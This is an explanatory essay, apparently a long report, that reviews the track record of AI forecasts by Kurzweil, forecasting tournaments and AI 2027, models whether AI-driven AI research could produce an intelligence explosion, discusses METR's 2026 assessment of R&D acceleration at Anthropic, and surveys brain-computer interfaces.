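Hans Moravec's early forecasts are harder to judge. His 1974 forecast assumed an Apollo-scale effort that nobody undertook. His next one was roughly right about hardware, since in 1997 Deep Blue passed his original estimate of the brain's speed, but Deep Blue could only play chess. It is too early to judge his later forecast of 2028.

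### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if they gave probabilities.

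"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) found that forecasters most often expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after making their prediction. This was true of 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Experts often disagreed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The predictions didn't fit this pattern. Of the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

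Experts are likely to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists have found that people develop reliable judgment when they do similar tasks many times and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts that human-level AI will arrive in twenty years gets no such feedback, and may retire before learning whether the prediction was right.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had explained their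 reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions by the forecaster's background.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

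The database probably also overstates how optimistic researchers were. MIRI points out that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counts his whole survey as one prediction.

It isn't necessarily irrational to keep forecasting that human-level AI is twenty years away. Anyone who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median date twenty years ahead, because 0.966<sup>20</sup> is about 0.5. But if that had been the true chance from 1960 onwards, human-level AI would have had an 83% chance of arriving by 2012. The fact that it didn't arrive is moderately good evidence that the twenty-year forecasters of the 1960s were too optimistic, whether or not they were biased.

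### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than most people who write about the future. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two.

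In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Their ratings were slightly more negative than positive. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings in total.

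| Scored by | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of ratings, so a statement that several people rated counts several times. Averaging by volunteer instead made very little difference to the 2009 figures.

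Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. Five of his predictions for 2019 were marked plainly false by every volunteer who rated them. All five were about virtual presence or touch, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The prediction volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

Other checks have also been unfavourable. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu marked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and gave him 7%. The table leaves out this figure because it comes from a different list and a single marker, but it shows how much a strict reading can lower the score.

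Like Kurzweil, the futurist Andy Hines graded his own team's forecasts generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 66% of their forecasts from the 1990s as correct and another 22% as essentially correct. The total, 88%, is two points above Kurzweil's score for himself.

### How the marking changes the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marks this correct, citing evidence that includes music players clipped to sleeves, processors in hearing aids, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He predicted well that people would carry small computers everywhere, but a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket, and few people in 2009 wore computers as earrings. Whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how literally the grader reads it.

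He also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 he defended this prediction as only a few years off, because IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it in 2012. He noted that it would be nearly eight times as fast as the best machine then running. Supercomputer speeds grow so fast that excusing a three-year delay means excusing a nearly eightfold shortfall.

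In a third example, the book predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. That is a score of 50% if the parts are counted as two predictions, but a failure, or perhaps half a point, if they are counted as one. Kurzweil has used two counts for his 2009 predictions, first 102 correct out of 108 and later 127 out of 147.

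Kurzweil counts 12 predictions that came true late as "essentially correct", but this matters less than critics tend to assume. Without them, his score falls from 86% to 78%, still far above what either group of volunteers gave him. Most of the gap between his score and theirs must come from how people read the wording, how they divided the text into predictions and what they believed about the technology of 2009. Some volunteers may not have known which products were on sale that year.

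Allowing forecasts extra time could matter a great deal for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. He made a film in which an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029, which loses him his bet with Mitchell Kapor, and passes in 2033. He argues that his view of the future would still be essentially correct in that case, since his critics expect the event to take centuries or never happen. That is a fair reply to those critics, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to plan for 2029 or 2033, and it means that a miss of a few years would almost never count as an error.

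### Do pocket computers say anything about human-level AI?

Even if Kurzweil marked his own predictions accurately, his 115 correct ones are much weaker evidence than 115 separate successes, because some depend on the same trend. Seven of the first eight predictions on his list concern small or portable computers, such as that they would be lighter, have no moving parts or lack keyboards. Most of these were likely to come true or fail together, depending on whether computers kept shrinking.

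Accuracy scores also depend on how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, but mostly for very conservative predictions, so the score doesn't show that he could forecast the singularity well.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning large amounts of ordinary work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Portable computers came mostly from grind, whereas in 2012 it was reasonable to think that human-level AI would need new insights. Much of the progress in AI since then has come from scaling up known methods, which makes Kurzweil's kind of success more relevant than it was. It would be less relevant if AI still lacks something that scaling can't supply.

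Kurzweil's record on AI is better than his record overall. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including speech recognition and translation. This is one reader's impression, but software matters most for his 2029 forecast.

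Kurzweil also applied the same method to medicine. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded up the starting figure and then assumed that it would accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the date for passing one year per year to 2029. Luu more broadly criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of a curve without asking what produces it, and for continuing to use the method after it had failed.

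### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions related to threats to humanity, including some about several measures of AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

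| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so general pessimism about technology can't explain these misses. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend.

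AI continued to progress faster than forecast. In his review of the 18 months to October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He said he had underestimated it too. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

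Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that expecting whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

He attributes his errors partly to how he extrapolated. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rose in a straight line. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so a forecast that adds only two more points for the next step will be far too low.

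People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of the 421 people who entered the 2025 contest on AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion) and overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, about three times the actual share).

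Todd relies heavily on evidence from mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI has advanced especially fast. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was an exception to the general pattern because it predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity in the scenario had changed with the pace they had predicted. Overall, the quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

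Changes that the scenario fitted into one year would take about 18 months at 65% of its predicted pace, and 16 months at 75%. This is a small error for such an aggressive scenario, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The individual predictions varied in accuracy more than the average suggests. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons advanced at 66% of the pace on the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They advanced at 104% of the pace on a corrected curve.

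Like Kurzweil, the group graded its own predictions, though it published the figures for each one. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%. The August grading also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, so part of the later improvement may come from what the group counted.

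### From a track record to a single date

Simon and Minsky expected human-level AI too early, which could justify adding decades to any expert's date, but recent underestimates of progress on FrontierMath could justify bringing it forward. The recent errors are more relevant to forecasts that extend current trends, because they concern the systems that are now improving. However, they are errors about test scores, and a person could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that human-level AI is far away, if the benchmarks miss most of what makes people useful.

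The fifteen failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found should count as fewer than fifteen independent failures, because they all failed for the same reason. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. If somebody had built it in 1980, many of those predictions would have been right.

So far, accuracy on short-term questions has been little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of human extinction. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries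 over to other kinds of questions.

One of the tournament's next batch of questions, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 99 to 91.

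## Why might human-level AI lead to a singularity?

Designing AI is intellectual work, so machines that match people at it could help build better machines, which would be even better at designing AI. Whether this feedback keeps accelerating progress depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. That is good evidence that the feedback has begun, but it doesn't show whether the feedback will strengthen or weaken.

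### Good's argument

I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion comes down to four claims:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine could do the same, and the gains would stay large.

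Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind. In a passage quoted in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The second claim follows from Good's definition, but the third needs more support. Thousands of people design an advanced machine over decades, using one another's work, so a machine could be a better designer than any one of them and still be unable to improve on what they built together. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap.

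The fourth claim is the weakest. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would improve forever, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first.

### AI that does AI research

Modern versions of the argument start with a less capable machine, one that can do an AI researcher's job of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A company could run many copies of it, and a better algorithm could improve all of them without a new chip factory.

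The feedback could then be fast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, even if training compute stopped growing. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. They gave the estimate wide error margins and have since replaced the model behind it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

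### The condition for an explosion

A simple model shows what separates an explosion from a slowdown. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does on a fixed set of chips, and let C be all the research effort so far. The number r is how many times A doubles when C doubles once. If AI does all the research, the speed of research rises in proportion to A. With suitable units,

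- A = C<sup>r</sup>
- dC/dt = A

To double A, researchers have to multiply C by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before, but the research also goes twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the change in time:

time for a doubling = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> × time for the previous one

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1, if the first doubling takes a year.

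| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.5 months | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| Fifth doubling | 4.8 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 1.5 months | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.4 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. The times add up to 1/(1 − 0.794), or about 4.8 years, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient by then. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. The software still improves a thousandfold in 25 years, but it never becomes infinitely efficient. Unlike Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, this model doesn't need rising spending to make growth accelerate, because its research workforce is itself software.

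Actual growth could not reach infinity. With r at 1.5, the thirtieth doubling would take about 11 hours, which is less time than a company needs to train a large model. Any task also requires some minimum amount of arithmetic, so software efficiency has a ceiling, though nobody knows where it is. As researchers approached that ceiling, each doubling would take more effort and r would fall. Once r fell below 1, progress would start to slow. The effects of an explosion would therefore depend heavily on how much growth occurred before it ended.

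### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If the number of researchers doubled once a year, r would be about 1.6. But researchers also need computing for experiments. If computing were the only input and grew 3.6-fold a year, as training compute has, r would be about 0.86. The same record of progress can therefore imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on which inputs count as research effort.

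Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. That is enough for an explosion in the simple model, but there would be no explosion if the estimate were slightly too high.

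### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of the evidence about this feedback came from models and past data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, added evidence from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

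The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

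METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

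Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR did disclose some awkward facts, including that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

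Anthropic's private estimate was similar to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

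Many people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The benchmark data also fit other explanations. Data from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump when its Mythos model arrived, with the same pace of progress before and after. METR's data on unreleased models are hard to reconcile with an unchanged pace, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits METR's data quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from a larger model trained with more compute, in which case it could be temporary.

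The blogger nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have got its boost from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024. On this explanation, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep rising if AI is driving the acceleration and the feedback is strong. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two.

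### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her estimate has three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to progress more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She puts this at two to three times.
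2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at its old rate. AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, so she puts it at about ten times today.

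Cotra compares a tenfold increase here to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She writes that if each speedup leads to further speedup, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the second step. If labour accounted for two thirds of research output instead of half, the required increase in effective labour would be about three to five times instead of four to nine. Because of the square root, doubling the pace of software progress again would take another fourfold increase in effective labour, plus whatever is needed to offset new ideas becoming harder to find.

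Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally reported for themselves. These reports are weak support, since METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speedup across all of researchers' activities very unlikely.

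Code output is a more objective measure, but it is hard to translate into research output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers' effective output had more than doubled if the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

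### Harder ideas and limited computing

The value of r already accounts for the most common objection to an explosion, which is that ideas get harder to find. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over the next four decades, transistor density doubled about twenty times, while yearly research effort doubled just over four times. That implies an r of around five, so r can stay far above 1 even when research gets much harder. However, chip density may be a poor guide to AI software, for which estimates of r are much lower.

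Limited computing power is a more serious obstacle. The simple model assumes that research goes twice as fast when software is twice as good. If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling of software then takes 2<sup>1/r − 1/2</sup> times as long as the last, and r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the one before, rather than 21% less time as in the simple model.

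Better software can ease this shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as software improved, the condition would again be r greater than 1. But some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, which would still need a lot of compute. Waiting for experiments to finish also limits how much research can speed up. If researchers spend a tenth of a project on a training run that they can't shorten, making everything else instantaneous would speed up the project only tenfold.

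Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that none of limited computing, the need for human help or harder algorithms would definitively slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure. He thinks Anthropic's speedup rules out the view that faster labour is useless unless computing also grows faster, but that a shortage of computing could still take effect later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

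After METR's assessment, Davidson made a large change to his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research and a smaller one to his estimate of whether an intelligence explosion will follow. He calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback never compounds.

### Would better software mean far greater intelligence?

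In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He says its supporters have to show that growth will accelerate for long enough to produce machines many times more intelligent than people. He doubts this because ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so an exponential rise in computing produces only steady improvement in play.

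One reply is that steady gains on a scale can have growing effects in the world, as the link between capability scores and AI revenue suggests. The model above also doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, because doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many copies run on the same chips. But Thorstad's point still applies to the resulting AI, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't have to produce a mind a thousand times as intelligent, or even one that people would find hard to understand.

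METR's assessment provides some of the direct evidence that Thorstad found missing. But a single doubling in pace at one company is much less than the long acceleration he asks supporters to show.

The gains might also be uneven. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where developers can easily measure success and train models to achieve it. AI researchers could become extremely good at improving scores on such tasks without comparable progress in political judgement or running a company.

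### Looking for a singularity in the economy

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2015), William Nordhaus proposed economic tests of whether a singularity was near. He reasoned that if machines were about to take over production, productivity growth should be speeding up, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and information technology should make up more of that capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. In a summary titled *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, C C (2018) adds that Nordhaus found long-standing weakness in productivity and no systematic rise in unemployment.

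In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, John Quiggin (2026) still sees "very little productivity growth" four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Such slow growth is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a few thousand people do most frontier AI research, and their work could speed up enormously before the effect appeared in national statistics.

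Nordhaus and Quiggin also emphasise how demand responds when computing gets cheaper. Suppose its price halves. If people buy 2.8 times as much, their spending on it rises by 40%, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes a larger share of the whole. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, spending falls by 30%, and overall growth depends more on everything that isn't improving quickly. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, which is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

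Quiggin (2026) writes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. He thinks superintelligent agents could make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI could transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In late November, he thought the second outcome looked slightly more plausible, but that nobody could tell for sure.

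In "The Singularity has been postponed", his October repost, Quiggin illustrates the same point with a book delivery. In 2005 he had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for delivery by steamship, though he could download many books in minutes. He also cited industry plans that allowed perhaps another 100-fold increase in computing power. Kurzweil's chart shows price-performance rising 11,200-fold since then, so that limit was much too low, but Quiggin's complaint about slow progress in the rest of the economy has held up better.

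Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 477* that it is "evident we're in the early stages of the singularity". He bases this on AI starting to work at the frontier of science, while Quiggin looks at productivity and transport. AI could plausibly be doing frontier science while parcels still take six weeks to arrive.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative and want more evidence on whether it can improve itself. But they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They contrast this with a belief they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove every such obstacle.

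According to *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, a machine that found drugs instantly would shorten the wait from twelve years to eight. Making the machine more intelligent would not shorten the wait further unless it also helped people run trials differently.

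This objection leaves Good's intelligence explosion possible, since the feedback could run inside a few companies that control their own software and chips, but it counts against a singularity in Ulam's sense, in which human affairs can't continue in their familiar form. Regulators could redesign trials, and better AI might show them how to do it safely, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a drug had long-term side effects.

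## Could brains be linked to computers on the predicted schedule?

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, using robots small enough to travel in the blood. This looks very unlikely on the evidence at the end of 2026. Brain-computer interfaces let a small number of paralysed people type, move a cursor or speak through a computer, but these devices sample a tiny part of the brain and mostly read signals from it without sending any back. A simpler link that did much less could plausibly arrive by 2045.

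### From the bloodstream to the cloud

Asked in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) when computers would supplement the average person's brain, Kurzweil answered "the 2030s". He described devices the size of blood cells that would act as gateways to the cloud. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, which appears in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he added that they would connect the top layers of the neocortex to a synthetic neocortex. Put together, the mechanism has four steps:

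1. The robots enter the bloodstream and travel to the brain's capillaries, its smallest blood vessels.
2. They exchange signals with nearby neurons in the neocortex.
3. They relay those signals to computers outside the body.
4. The synthetic neocortex does some of the thinking and sends the results back the same way.

Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* that Ray Kurzweil imagined making the robots from DNA strands and expected people to send emails and photos directly to the brain and back up their memories.

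Capillaries are an attractive route because almost every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one. Robots travelling through them could in principle reach the whole neocortex without anyone opening the skull. But the narrowest capillaries are no wider than a red blood cell, which has to bend to get through, so a rigid robot of the same size could block them.

Kurzweil's books give several dates for implants and brain links.

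| Book | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Paraplegic people routinely walk with the help of computer-controlled nerve stimulation and robotic supports | 2019 | Date passed, not yet routine |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Engineers have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain, and implants that improve memory and reasoning are becoming available | 2029 | Not yet due |
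| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Nanobots in the brain create virtual reality from inside the nervous system | 2030s | Not yet due |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Nanobots connect the neocortex to the cloud | 2030s | Not yet due |

The 1999 prediction for 2029 will be the first about the link itself that can be checked. It will probably prove wrong, because the leading companies are still testing whether much simpler implants are safe and useful for people with paralysis.

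### What the devices do now

A firing neuron causes a small change in voltage that a nearby electrode can detect. To train a brain-computer interface, researchers record these signals while a person attempts known movements or sentences. Software learns which patterns go with each attempt, then translates new patterns into text or commands. Musacchio (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from several neurons, and that one neuron's signal often appears on several electrodes.

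The table shows four of the best-known companies.

| Company | Position of electrodes | Number of electrodes | People implanted | Purpose | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | On threads in the cortex | Over 1,000 | More than 30 | Controlling computers and other devices | US approval to start a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | In a large vein beside the cortex | 16 in the first version | 10 with the first version | Controlling computers | Enrolment paused for trial of the second version |
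| Paradromics | In the cortex | 421 | First participant using it by September | Speech and text | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Neuroscience | On a film laid on the brain's surface | 1,024 | Dozens, temporarily | Recording brain activity, and eventually controlling computers | US clearance in 2025 for use of up to 30 days |

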